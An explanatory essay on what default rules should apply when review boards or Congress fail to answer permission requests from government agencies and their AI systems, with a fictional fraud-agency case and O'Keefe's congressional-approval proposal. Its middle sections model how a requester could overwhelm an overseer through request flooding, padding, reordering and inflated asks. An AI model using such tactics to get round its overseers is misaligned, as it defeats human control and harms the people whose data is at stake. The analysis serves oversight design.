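# Default approval and default refusal when overseers of government AI do not answer

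## What an unanswered request is

Many official acts need a second body's permission. A tax office may have to ask a privacy board before it hands over records, and an intelligence agency may have to ask a court. If no answer comes in time, a default rule settles whether the act may go ahead. Lawyers in Europe call this administrative silence. ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, divides the rules for it into a negative model, where silence counts as refusal, and a positive model, where it counts as approval. Most legal systems provide for both. Government use of artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question wherever an agency, or the AI system itself, has to ask permission before acting.

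Suppose a fraud investigation agency's AI system requests permission from a review board to pool tax, travel and phone-location records on 40,000 people, to find claimants whose declared income doesn't match how they live. The board has 72 hours to answer, and by the deadline it has neither approved nor refused the request.

The case is fictional, but governments already match records on a larger scale. In 2025 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to check names and addresses from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) against tax records. Hussein (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*, that ICE asked for the addresses of more than 1.2 million people and got last-known addresses for about 47,000. The Treasury's inspector general found that the automated matching was flawed and that some incomplete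 or inaccurate addresses had been accepted as valid. A federal judge had already ruled in February 2026 that the IRS broke the law by disclosing the records.

### The terms, on the case of the 40,000

The *requester* is the official, agency or AI system that asks for permission to act, here the agency's AI system. The *checker* is the person or body whose permission the requester needs, or who may object, here the review board. The *review window* is the time the checker has to answer before the default rule applies, here 72 hours. *Silence* means that the window has closed with neither approval nor refusal, whatever the reason. If a board member asks on day two what the phone records are for, and the board then neither approves nor refuses the request before the window closes, that still counts as silence, unless the rule pauses the window when the checker asks a question.

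Under *default-allow*, the requested action goes ahead if the board does not answer, so the system starts pooling the records after 72 hours. Under *default-deny*, the action is blocked if the board does not answer, and the records stay in their separate databases. *Temporary permission* lets the system pool the records at once, before the board has read the request, but the system must stop after 72 hours unless the board has approved by then. If the board does not answer, the agency has still had three days with the pooled data.

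Default-allow is easy to find in ordinary administration. In Poland, for example, applications in selected matters count as approved if the authority neither decides nor objects by the statutory deadline, according to gov.pl's *Silent Approval Procedure*, a government notice to businesses.

Some deadlines have no default. The closest American counterpart to the board in the case is the Data Integrity Board. An agency must have one if it takes part in computer matching, such as comparing its records with another agency's to see who qualifies for a benefit, and the board approves or declines each matching agreement (Ortiz 2022, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, Congressional Research Service). Its members include the agency's senior privacy official and, if the agency has one, its inspector general. For matches meant to catch fraud and improper payments, the U.S. Code's *Do Not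 Pay Initiative* provision requires that the board "shall respond to the proposal" within 60 days, but it sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Since agencies generally need an agreement before they exchange the records, a board's silence probably works as default-deny in practice.

When a European Union institution does not answer a request, the matter can go to court under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *Silence of the EU Authorities* (Eliantonio, 2020) explains that the silence counts as neither approval nor refusal, and that the court reviews whether the inaction was lawful. Under a similar rule, the agency in the fraud inquiry could bring a complaint against the board but would not have permission to pool anything.

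A government can also remove the need for a request, so that no default applies. The American provision lets the head of the agency that runs Do Not Pay, a system for checking payments against databases such as death records, waive the requirement for a matching agreement. On 3 September 2025 the Treasury Secretary authorised a four-year waiver for a class of these matches, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), lists the criteria a matching programme must meet to qualify.

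### Approving a system and approving an act

*Deployment approval* is permission to put an AI system to use. *Action approval* is permission for a single act by a system already in use. The request about the 40,000 people is for action approval, because it covers a single act by a fraud system that is already running.

Somebody presumably had to approve the system itself before that. For US federal agencies, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the requirements in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. They cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect civil rights, safety, access to government services and the like. Systems that detect fraud against government services or track people's physical location in law enforcement are presumed to be high-impact. The agency has to test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment.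 A reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in development comments on the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. However, the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements with a written justification and can exempt small pilots by certifying them. The memorandum also exempts the intelligence agencies.

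Action approval is a much smaller procedure. Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for programmers who build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), gives an example. An agent wants to transfer $5,000 to a vendor. The policy file marks transfers as needing human approval, so the software opens a ticket with the agent's identity, the action and the reason, and suspends the agent. A manager can approve or deny the request. If the manager does neither within 300 seconds, the software denies or allows the transfer, depending on the default the programmer set. The tutorial recommends denial, reasoning that an action too trivial to need a human's answer would not have been sent to a human.

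A broad deployment approval leaves few actions that need their own approval. If the official who signed for the fraud system had already agreed that it could combine phone-location data with tax records, the system would not have needed to send a request, and the 72 hours would never have started. Default-allow is therefore a bigger concession at deployment than for a single transfer, because one missed deadline at deployment could allow every later act the system is built for.

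Some acts can't wait for approval. OMB gives the example of an automated safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm, where it would not be practicable for a person to approve the activation. For a system like that, people can ask for permission only when the decision to deploy it is being made.

### Why no answer comes

The board in the fraud case may have had too much to read. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". That is one official's view, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection defended human review at the same event. But the complaint predates the current cuts. In 2014, officials at six agencies told GAO,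 the audit office of Congress, that reviews of matching agreements were lengthy and took a lot of resources.

A request can also go unanswered because the members of an overseeing body are away, or because they meet and can't agree. Both happened in Congress in June 2026, when a surveillance law known as Section 702 was about to expire. Attempts at a temporary extension met opposition from both parties (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and the House left Washington for a scheduled recess with no renewal in place (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) attributed the expiry in its headline to "inaction in Congress", but some of that inaction was opposition. When a law expires on a fixed date, voting down a renewal has the same legal effect as never reaching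 it, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the overseer refused or failed to decide.

Communications can also fail. The network may have gone down on the second day, when the board had drafted a refusal but not yet sent it. The request may also never have reached the board. Microsoft mentions a request that lands in a queue nobody checks, in which case the board wouldn't know it had anything to answer.

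A board may also deliberately let the deadline pass to get the outcome it wants without signing a decision. It can block the pooling this way under default-deny, or let it go ahead under default-allow.

A plain default rule treats all these causes of silence alike. The timer in Microsoft's example runs for 300 seconds, and the default that follows is the same whether the manager is on holiday or has never seen the ticket. A rule that treats the causes differently has to say how, and some are easier to write for than others. If the response window opens only when the board acknowledges the request, a lost message no longer counts as silence, although a board can then stall by not acknowledging the request. The rule can pause the window during an outage, which lawyers call *tolling*, and it can send a tied vote to another official. Overload is harder to handle because the main evidence for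 it may be the board's own word, and a board that is stalling will also say that it is overloaded.

### What a "no" leaves in place

Whether default-deny is the cautious choice depends on what the agency happened to ask for. In the case of the 40,000 people, it seems cautious because a refusal leaves their records where they were.

Section 702, part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets US intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners whom the agencies believe to be abroad. By the government's own figures, as McDaniel notes, this collection feeds into over 60% of the intelligence briefing that the president gets each day. Because the law expires unless Congress renews it, the executive has to keep asking for permission to continue. If Congress does not answer, that counts as a refusal, which ought to end the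 programme even though it is already running.

The authority for surveillance under FISA Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, and as of 18 November it was still unsettled whether a renewal would go into the annual defence bill. The collection continued anyway. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection rests on certifications that a special court approves once a year, and that a separate clause lets it continue until the current certification expires. The court had approved a one-year certification in March. Somebody who knew only that silence meant "no" would have wrongly expected the collection to stop in June.

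Suppose the AI system in the fraud inquiry instead asks for permission to stop benefit payments to 300 of the people it has flagged. If the board does not answer and the rule is default-deny, the payments continue. Honest claimants keep their income, and the agency keeps paying any dishonest ones. The computer-matching law also puts the burden on the agency. As Ortiz explains, an agency must verify the results of a match before it suspends, reduces or ends a benefit, and the person must have an opportunity to contest the information.

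The agency could instead word the request so that payments to flagged claimants end after 30 days unless the board lets them continue. The rule is still default-deny, but all 300 people now lose their payments if the board does not answer. Whoever words the request can therefore decide much of what happens if it gets no answer.

| What the requester asks for | Result if silence means yes | Result if silence means no |
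|---|---|---|
| Leave to pool records on 40,000 people | Pooling begins | Records stay separate (no change) |
| Leave to continue a running surveillance programme | Collection continues (no change) | Collection stops |
| Leave to stop benefit payments | Payments stop | Payments continue (no change) |
| Leave to continue benefit payments | Payments continue (no change) | Payments stop |

A default rule has to specify what happens when the overseer does not answer, because "denied" can mean several things. When a surveillance programme loses its permission, the agency might only have to stop collecting new messages, or it might also have to lock or delete the old ones. When temporary permission to pool records runs out, the agency might delete the combined file or only stop searching it. A usable rule for the fraud case could be that if the board has not answered within 72 hours, the tax, travel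 and phone records stay in separate databases and the agency deletes any combined copy within a day.

### Why AI makes the default matter more

Congress and the Data Integrity Boards had this problem without AI. But an AI system can send requests faster than people can read them, so a rule meant for the occasional missed deadline may decide most cases. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* similarly argues that AI's speed will make it harder for ordinary human oversight to keep up, although it also expects AI systems to leave records that other AI systems can check.

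The same article warns that AI will replace officials who could refuse an unlawful order or delay carrying it out. Such officials can hold up a request even where no formal review window exists. *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) reports that in 2025 the IRS's chief counsel, Andrew De Mello, refused a Department of Homeland Security demand for more than 7 million home addresses because it did not comply with the law, and that he was out of the job two days later. Meanwhile, IRS engineers were finishing a system to automate the sharing.

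## How the default shifts power between requester and checker

When the IRS's chief counsel turned down the demand for 7 million addresses, the requester had an answer from somebody who had looked at the request. Silence involves no such judgement. Default-allow lets some actions go ahead that the checker would have refused, while default-deny blocks some that the checker would have approved. Which rule is better depends first on which of these mistakes does more harm. But the rule also changes how both sides behave, and that can matter more than the mistakes.

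### What an unanswered request costs

Let r be the chance that the checker answers in time, and b the share of requests that the checker ought to refuse. Let H be the harm from a wrongful action and D the loss from blocking a good one. Assume that the checker gets every answered request right, although real reviewers make mistakes too. All the cost then comes from silence. Averaged over all the requests sent, it is:

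- (1 − r)bH under default-allow
- (1 − r)(1 − b)D under default-deny

The factor 1 − r appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Default-deny has the lower expected loss whenever bH is larger than (1 − b)D. A lower response rate widens the gap between the two defaults but doesn't change which is better, at least while b stays fixed.

Suppose the checker ought to refuse 5% of requests, a wrongful action does 100 units of harm, and blocking a good request does 2. An unanswered request then leads to an average of 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of harm under default-allow and 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 under default-deny. If a wrongful action does only 10 units of harm, the average falls to 0.5 under default-allow but stays at 1.9 under default-deny, so default-allow is much better. The two rules lead to equal harm when a wrongful action does 38 units, which is 19 times the harm of blocking a good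 request, because there are 19 good requests for every bad one.

Estimating H and D is harder than the arithmetic. If the fraud agency can send a blocked request again next week, D is only the harm from a week's delay. H is also small if the agency can fully undo an action, but nobody can recall a leaked file of phone locations. The agency usually bears most of D, while H falls largely on the 40,000 people in the records, who take no part in the procedure. An agency that supplies its own estimates will probably find that default-allow does less harm.

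### Sending more than the checker can read

A requester can lower r, the share of requests the board answers, by sending more requests. Suppose a board can answer 900 requests a month and receives 1,000, of which it should refuse 5%. It leaves 100 unanswered. If the agency's AI system sends 5,000 instead, with the same share that should be refused, the board leaves 4,100 unanswered and r falls from 0.9 to 0.18.

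| | 1,000 requests | 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the board refuses | 45 | 45 |
| Requests without an answer | 100 | 4,100 |
| Actions that go ahead under default-allow | 955 | 4,955 |
| of which wrongful | 5 | 205 |
| Actions that go ahead under default-deny | 855 | 855 |
| Good actions blocked under default-deny | 95 | 3,895 |

Under default-allow, the requester gains when the board is overloaded. At this reading rate, the board can refuse at most 45 requests a month, so nearly all the agency's other requests go through. Under default-deny, the extra 4,000 requests gain the agency nothing and may crowd out requests it cares about more. A checker that dislikes the programme gains instead, because it can limit permissions by working slowly, without having to give a reason.

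The default also affects who wants the board to have enough staff. Under default-deny, an agency that needs permissions has a motive to pay for more reviewers, while under default-allow it gets more requests approved if the board shrinks. That second incentive is a problem for a body like the Data Integrity Board, which sits inside the agency whose matching agreements it reviews. But default-deny is vulnerable under heavy load, because an agency with 3,895 good requests blocked every month has a strong argument for abolishing the review.

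Overload is also likely to change which requests the agency sends. Under default-allow, a request that the board would refuse has a 10% chance of being approved when the agency sends 1,000 requests, and an 82% chance when it sends 5,000. Under default-deny, the chance is zero at either volume. An agency that notices the higher chance under default-allow has a reason to send requests it would once have dropped, which would raise b.

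Even with the same 1,000 requests, the requester can raise b among the ones that get no answer. Fifty of the 1,000 are bad. If the board reads in random order, about 5 of these end up in the unanswered 100. But if the agency sends the bad ones last, or makes them long and technical, so that the board reaches none of them, half of the unanswered requests are bad. With H = 10, the average loss per unanswered request is then 5 under default-allow and 1 under default-deny, although default-allow had looked clearly better before. If the board can instead pick out the riskiest requests and read them first, it catches all 50, and default-allow causes no loss. So for low-harm actions, the choice of default may depend on who controls the reading order.

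Padding is another tactic, and it can make the formula favor the wrong rule. Suppose the agency adds 4,000 harmless and pointless requests to its usual 1,000, so that only 1% of the 5,000 are bad. Reading 900 at random, the board catches about 9 bad requests instead of 45, and under default-allow 41 wrongful actions go ahead instead of 5. Yet with b = 0.01, H = 100 and D = 2, the formula gives an average loss per unanswered request of 1 for default-allow and 1.98 for default-deny, which makes default-allow look better. The value of D is too high, because nobody loses anything when a pointless request is blocked. The true average loss under default-deny is 0.38.

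All of this can happen without any official intending it. If an agency rewards its fraud team for the number of investigations it finishes, the team may set up its AI system to send more requests without thinking about the board.

### Asking for more because refusal is worse

The requester also chooses how much to ask for, and that choice depends on the *reversion outcome*, which is what happens if the parties reach no decision. The standard model comes from spending referendums. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) looks at officials who offer voters a single budget to accept or reject. It calls such an official the agenda setter and assumes that the setter wants to spend as much as possible. If the voters reject the budget, the law fixes how much the officials can spend.

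The same model applies to the fraud agency. Suppose it wants to keep claimants' phone-location history for as many days as it can. The board thinks 30 days is right, because fewer would let fraud go undetected and more would be too intrusive. The board dislikes each day above or below 30 equally, and it can only accept or reject the agency's proposal.

A board that wants the agency to keep 30 days of history will accept any proposal up to 60 days if a refusal would leave the agency with none, because zero and 60 are equally far from 30. If the law already lets the agency keep 20 days, a refusal leaves the board only 10 days from its preference, so it won't accept more than 40.

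| Days the agency keeps after a refusal | Most it can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 45 | 45 |

In the last row, the agency already has more than the board likes, so it proposes nothing and keeps its 45 days. Below 30 days, the lower the agency's legal fallback, the more it gets. Romer and Rosenthal call this kind of result "seemingly perverse". Their example is a highway department that must pull down an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition.

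Oregon later provided a test. Its school districts had to ask voters to approve spending above a legal base that dated from 1916 and was very low or zero in many districts. In 1987 the state introduced a "safety net", which let a district whose voters said no still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with what would happen if they voted no. Romer and Rosenthal had built the original model, but the change in the law could have shown it to be wrong.

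The model assumes that everybody votes, that the setter knows exactly what each voter wants, and that there is only one round. Its most important simplification is that voters can't make a counter-offer. A board that wants 30 days gets exactly that if it can reply "30 days, and no more", but if it can only say yes or no, it may have to accept 60, which it likes no better than zero. Permission to attach conditions can therefore help a checker a great deal.

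Congress was then considering bills to make agencies justify their programmes from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal also warned that this could strengthen the agencies, especially if overloaded committees grew lax about reviewing programmes that most members would never end. Section 702 has some of these features, since a member of Congress who wants changes has to risk losing the programme. But a certification kept the collection going after the lapse in June 2026. This made the reversion outcome much milder than losing the programme entirely, so the executive's threat was weaker than the model would suggest.

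In all of these cases the checker answers. When it doesn't, default-allow gives the requester another advantage, because the requester gets whatever it asked for. Suppose again that a refusal means 0 days. The agency can ask for 60 days, which it will get whether or not the board reads the request, or for 365, which it will get only if the board doesn't. If the board reads 90% of requests (r = 0.9), asking for 365 yields 36.5 days on average, so the agency does better with 60. If the board reads 18% (r = 0.18), asking for 365 yields about 299. The larger request is better for the agency once the board misses more than about one request in six. An overloaded board working under default-allow should therefore expect bigger requests as well as more of them. Under default-deny, asking for more than 60 days never helps the agency.

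### The votes a president needs

When the checker is Congress, the default also determines how many members the president has to persuade. The figures below assume that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote.

If both houses must approve an action, the president needs 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate (or 50 and the vice president's tie-breaking vote). A filibuster, in which senators refuse to end debate, can raise the number needed in the Senate to 60.

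If the action stands unless Congress rejects it, opponents have to pass a *joint resolution of disapproval*, which the president can veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026), overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. The president therefore needs only 146 representatives or 34 senators to sustain the veto. If the first chamber to vote fails to override, the other does not vote.

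| Rule | If Congress is silent | Votes that let the action stand |
|---|---|---|
| Both houses must approve | Action blocked | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
| Both houses may reject, with no veto | Action stands | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
| Both houses may reject, but the president may veto | Action stands | 146 representatives or 34 senators |

Silence has the same effect under the last two rules, but a president with a veto needs far fewer supporters in Congress. American emergency powers moved from the rule without a veto to the rule with one. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let the two houses end a presidential emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such a "legislative veto" was unconstitutional, and Congress then had to use joint resolutions, which a president can veto. The Niskanen Center's *There's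 Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System*, testimony from a Washington think tank, describes how the same ruling upset similar arrangements for war powers and arms sales.

The difference mattered in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall. Majorities in Congress voted against the emergency in March and again in October, but it stayed in force both times, according to the ACLU's *It's Past Time Congress Reined in the President's Emergency Powers*. Under the 1976 rule, either vote would have ended it. Congress also needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto when it tries to reject agency regulations under the Congressional Review Act.

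The ARTICLE ONE Act, a proposed bill, would reverse the default. According to *The ARTICLE ONE Act*, a summary by Protect Democracy, which supports the bill, a declared emergency would end after 30 days unless majorities of both houses approved it, and filibusters on the question would be barred. The president would then need 218 representatives and 51 senators to keep an emergency in force. Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* calls this "a simple flip", but it would shift a great deal of power from the president to Congress.

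### Making silence unpleasant

A lawmaker might choose a default because one side dislikes it. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner developed this idea for contracts in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Courts usually fill a gap in a contract with what most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes use a *penalty default* instead, a term that one party doesn't want, so that this party has to raise the issue before signing.

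Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft for repair. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, since the carrier had no way of knowing that so much depended on the delivery. The rule puts the burden of disclosure on the miller because only the miller has the information. A miller with a lot at stake then has a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can take more care and charge for it.

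Default-deny puts pressure on the requester. Only the agency knows why it wants the phone records, so if silence blocks the request, it has a motive to explain itself early and in words the board can read quickly. Default-allow puts the pressure on the checker, who must read and respond or accept an action it might have stopped. Default-allow makes more sense when the checker already has the information it needs and is merely slow. A rule can also combine the two, for instance by starting the countdown to automatic approval only once the request lists all the data involved.

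Economists and lawyers have disputed the theory. Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, asks whether there is any theoretical case for such rules. In his reply, "Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults", Ayres reads Maskin as holding that they aren't efficient, and adds that the law professor Eric Posner thinks contract law contains none. Posner's claim matters little here even if it is right, because a legislature can write a penalty default into a statute whatever courts do with contracts. Efficiency is a fair worry, though. If the board is silent because it can't keep up, default-allow punishes it for something it can't change, and the people in the records suffer the consequences.

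The length of the review window can also put pressure on either side. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, since it determines who benefits sooner and who bears the costs later. They think legislatures should use timing rules to keep representatives closer to what the public wants and to correct faults in deliberation. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, treat the deadlines Congress sets for agencies as a neglected way to control them.

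A review window gives even a weak checker some power. Under default-allow, a board that never refuses anything can still delay every action for 72 hours, and if a suspect is about to move money abroad, that delay may have the same effect as a refusal. A longer window helps the board only with a temporary rush of requests. If 5,000 requests arrive every month and the board can read 900, extending the window only makes the queue longer.

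Delay can also be useful. Fagan and Khan describe an earlier model in which lawmakers delay a rule longer when they expect the legal situation to become clearer and would gain little from acting at once. This suggests allowing more time to decide on a new AI system while test results are still coming in, and little time to decide on a request to trace a payment that is about to disappear.

### When the checker would rather not vote

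Politicians often don't mind when the default goes against them, although the discussion so far assumes that checkers do. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of deadlines for federal regulations, notes that members of Congress time their positions to get the most credit for easy votes and the least political damage from hard ones. A default that produces the right result without a vote helps a member who would otherwise face a hard one.

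Many members of Congress want the federal borrowing limit to go up, because the government might otherwise default on its debts, but few want to be seen raising it. In 2011 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, proposed that the president request each increase and that it take effect unless Congress disapproved. *The Procedural Side of Senator Mitch McConnell's Debt Ceiling Fix*, a Brookings analysis, points out that this put the burden on the president, and that members of the president's own party could vote to disapprove the increase and then vote to sustain the president's veto of that disapproval. They would have a vote against more debt on their record, and the limit would still rise.

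Congress enacted a version of this that summer. In January 2012 McConnell himself moved that the Senate take up a resolution against one of the increases, as the Congressional Record's *Disapproval of the President's Exercise of Authority to Increase the Debt Limit* (2012) shows, but the increase went through. Later that year the Obama administration wanted to use what it called the "McConnell provision" again, giving Congress 15 days to disapprove, according to Roll Call's *Republicans Press Then Drop Bid for Senate Vote on Debt Limit Plan* (2012).

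This rule fails as a penalty default. It was meant to make inaction a problem for the checker, Congress, but many members preferred not to act. The 15-day deadline doesn't fix this, because members who don't want to decide can just let it pass.

Default approval can still do some good. Members of Congress defend the military bases in their own districts even when most of them agree that the country has too many. In five rounds between 1988 and 2005, Congress had an independent commission draw up a list of bases to close. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report* (2015) explains that the list took effect automatically unless Congress enacted a joint resolution rejecting all of it. Members therefore couldn't trade votes to save individual bases. Congress had deliberately limited its own power, and its members could blame the commission for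 the closures.

Members of Congress sometimes had to cast a recorded vote even under that default. On 27 October 2005, the House voted on a resolution to reject that year's list of base closures, and 324 members voted no, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 548* (2005). Still, voting to keep a whole list is easier to defend at home than voting to close a particular base.

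The National Emergencies Act of 1976 told Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but an emergency continued whether or not Congress reviewed it. The Niskanen Center says that Congress ignored the review requirement for over forty years, and counts more than 40 emergencies still active. Law & Liberty's *Regulate Now, Obey the Law Later* says that most of the hundreds of deadlines Congress has set for agencies are "written in order to be missed". That is a commentator's judgement and may be too cynical, but *Racing the clock*, a more measured study by Farber (2017), also calls the case for deadlines "an uneasy one". Farber thinks deadlines would work better if the parties shared more information and had some way to enforce the deals they reach.

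Default-deny also lets a board block a request by not answering, which avoids a quarrel with the agency's director. But the agency then doesn't learn what was wrong with the request, so it may well send the same one again.

Reversing the default therefore won't make a reluctant checker take responsibility. That requires making silence harder to hide. The ARTICLE ONE Act would let any member force a vote on an emergency, so the leaders of either chamber couldn't protect their colleagues by keeping the vote off the agenda. For the fraud board, a rule could require a public notice of every request that runs out of time, naming the members who didn't vote. The notice should also give the number of requests the board received that week, to help readers tell overload from evasion.

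## Silence as refusal in proposals for approving government AI

A US federal agency doesn't normally need permission from Congress to start using a new AI system. It follows the White House's rules, and if Congress does nothing, the system goes ahead. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes reversing this default for the uses most open to abuse by requiring the executive to get a specific act of Congress for each such system.

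### How the approval would work

Congress would first name *protected use cases*, areas of government where AI could threaten the constitutional order and where courts can do little afterwards. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. A statute would then ban AI from these areas unless Congress had explicitly authorised it. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. The ban wouldn't affect the many agencies that do no work in these areas.

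The statute would also approve narrow AI systems in advance, because systems that do one limited job are unlikely to replace enough civil servants to matter. It would also approve testing and development, since an agency can't describe a system to Congress until it has built one. Congress would fund prototypes generously, partly so that companies would build them even though Congress might reject the result.

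When a prototype was ready, the executive would send Congress a report on that system, covering the models it runs on, its safeguards, its test results, who may use it and for what. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary law permitting the deployment, and the president would sign it. The ban would stay in force for every other system. Congress could add an expiry date, limit the scale of the deployment, or cancel the permission if the agency broke any safeguard. It could also list changes the agency may make without asking again, such as security fixes.

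Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated. The comparison isn't very encouraging, because criminal prosecutions under the act are almost unknown. Under either law, the Justice Department would have to prosecute the president's own staff. The threat may deter vendors more, because they also have to deal with the next administration.

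A new Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO) would help members judge the proposals. It would have majority and minority staffs, some shared nonpartisan staff, and secure computers where members could try prototypes. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to depend on the executive's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAIRO would still rely heavily on tests run by the executive and outside groups, so its staff would need to be good at finding faults in those tests.

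The system that would pool records on 40,000 people would probably need this permission, because it investigates fraud. The review board's 72 hours would matter only later, for action approval. O'Keefe gives Congress no such review window, so Congress can leave a request unanswered indefinitely without anyone having to announce a refusal.

Congress could rewrite the request, which the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model cannot do. A president who vetoed the rewritten version would be left with no system.

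### Testing the argument

O'Keefe argues that Congress should examine government AI systems one by one before they start work, and gives four reasons. The systems will replace officials who might refuse an improper order. One system could eventually do the work of a whole department. Rules written in advance can't cover everything such a system might do. And for some abuses, a remedy afterwards comes too late.

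Officials do sometimes refuse, as the IRS's chief counsel did in 2025. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns of a more extreme case. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, but a leader who could replace them with loyal AI systems would no longer need their support. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, though, and it expects pressure to make government systems follow the law. Its scenarios also involve AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

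AI companies can also refuse. O'Keefe starts from a dispute in which the Defense Department designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Senator Chris Coons's office accuses the department of trying to blacklist AI companies for insisting on safeguards and prohibiting mass surveillance. So automation leaves some room for human refusal, but the government can punish a company for refusing or buy from a more willing competitor.

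The claim that one system could do a department's work is a prediction. O'Keefe reasons that the Senate confirms only the most senior officials because it has no time to vote on everyone, and that a system with that much responsibility deserves the same scrutiny as a department head. Congress will get a few important requests if a few large systems do most of the work, but if agencies want hundreds of smaller systems, it will get more requests than it can handle, and most of those systems will stay blocked.

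It is also hard to tell which systems are important. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, discuss a provision in the defence policy act for fiscal 2026 that requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, defined to exclude any with fewer than 500 users a year. They point out that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people.

Existing rules have gaps. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, reports a GAO finding that OMB's guidance doesn't adequately address 8 of 10 privacy challenges from AI. But GAO recommended that OMB fix the guidance, so the finding is better evidence that the current rules are poor than that good rules are impossible. O'Keefe has a stronger argument. AI companies don't shape their models with strict rules alone, but also write descriptions of good character. Good character is hard to define in a statute, but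 it can be examined at a hearing, as a nominee's character is in the Senate.

A law that permits a deployment is written in advance, so the system will meet situations that nobody raised at the hearing. The system will also change, since companies release new models many times a year. O'Keefe would let agencies maintain core functions, improve interfaces and strengthen security without asking for approval again, but that doesn't settle whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one counts as maintenance or as a new system.

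The fourth premise, that remedies can come too late, has good support. The court ruled against the IRS in February 2026, after ICE had already received the addresses. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines data the government already holds lawfully, looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. A government could use it against its opponents and spare its allies. The defendants might all be guilty, and claims of selective prosecution are hard to win. The premise fails where an agency can fully undo a mistake, but O'Keefe mainly wants to require approval for uses where later remedies are limited.

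These premises make a good case for somebody outside the executive to examine such systems first. They don't show that Congress has to do it, or that each approval needs a statute. A court or an independent board could also do it, and would probably answer sooner. O'Keefe prefers Congress because its approval would give these systems democratic legitimacy.

### If Congress never answers

O'Keefe says that perhaps the most compelling objection is that Congress is gridlocked and ill-equipped to judge complex technology. A useful system could stay blocked without anyone deciding against it, and the record of 2026 makes this easy to believe.

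The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, is one of the few bills that Congress is expected to pass every year. On 14 July 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating its version, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its own version a week later by 216 to 212. There were two disputes over the bill, both unrelated to AI. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats in both chambers objected to the war in Iran. The House had also arranged to attach a voter identification bill, and President Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until that bill reached him.

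Budgets are also late. In fiscal 2025, the military ran on a stopgap budget for a whole year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but on 15 November the committee still had only a draft of the defence spending bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

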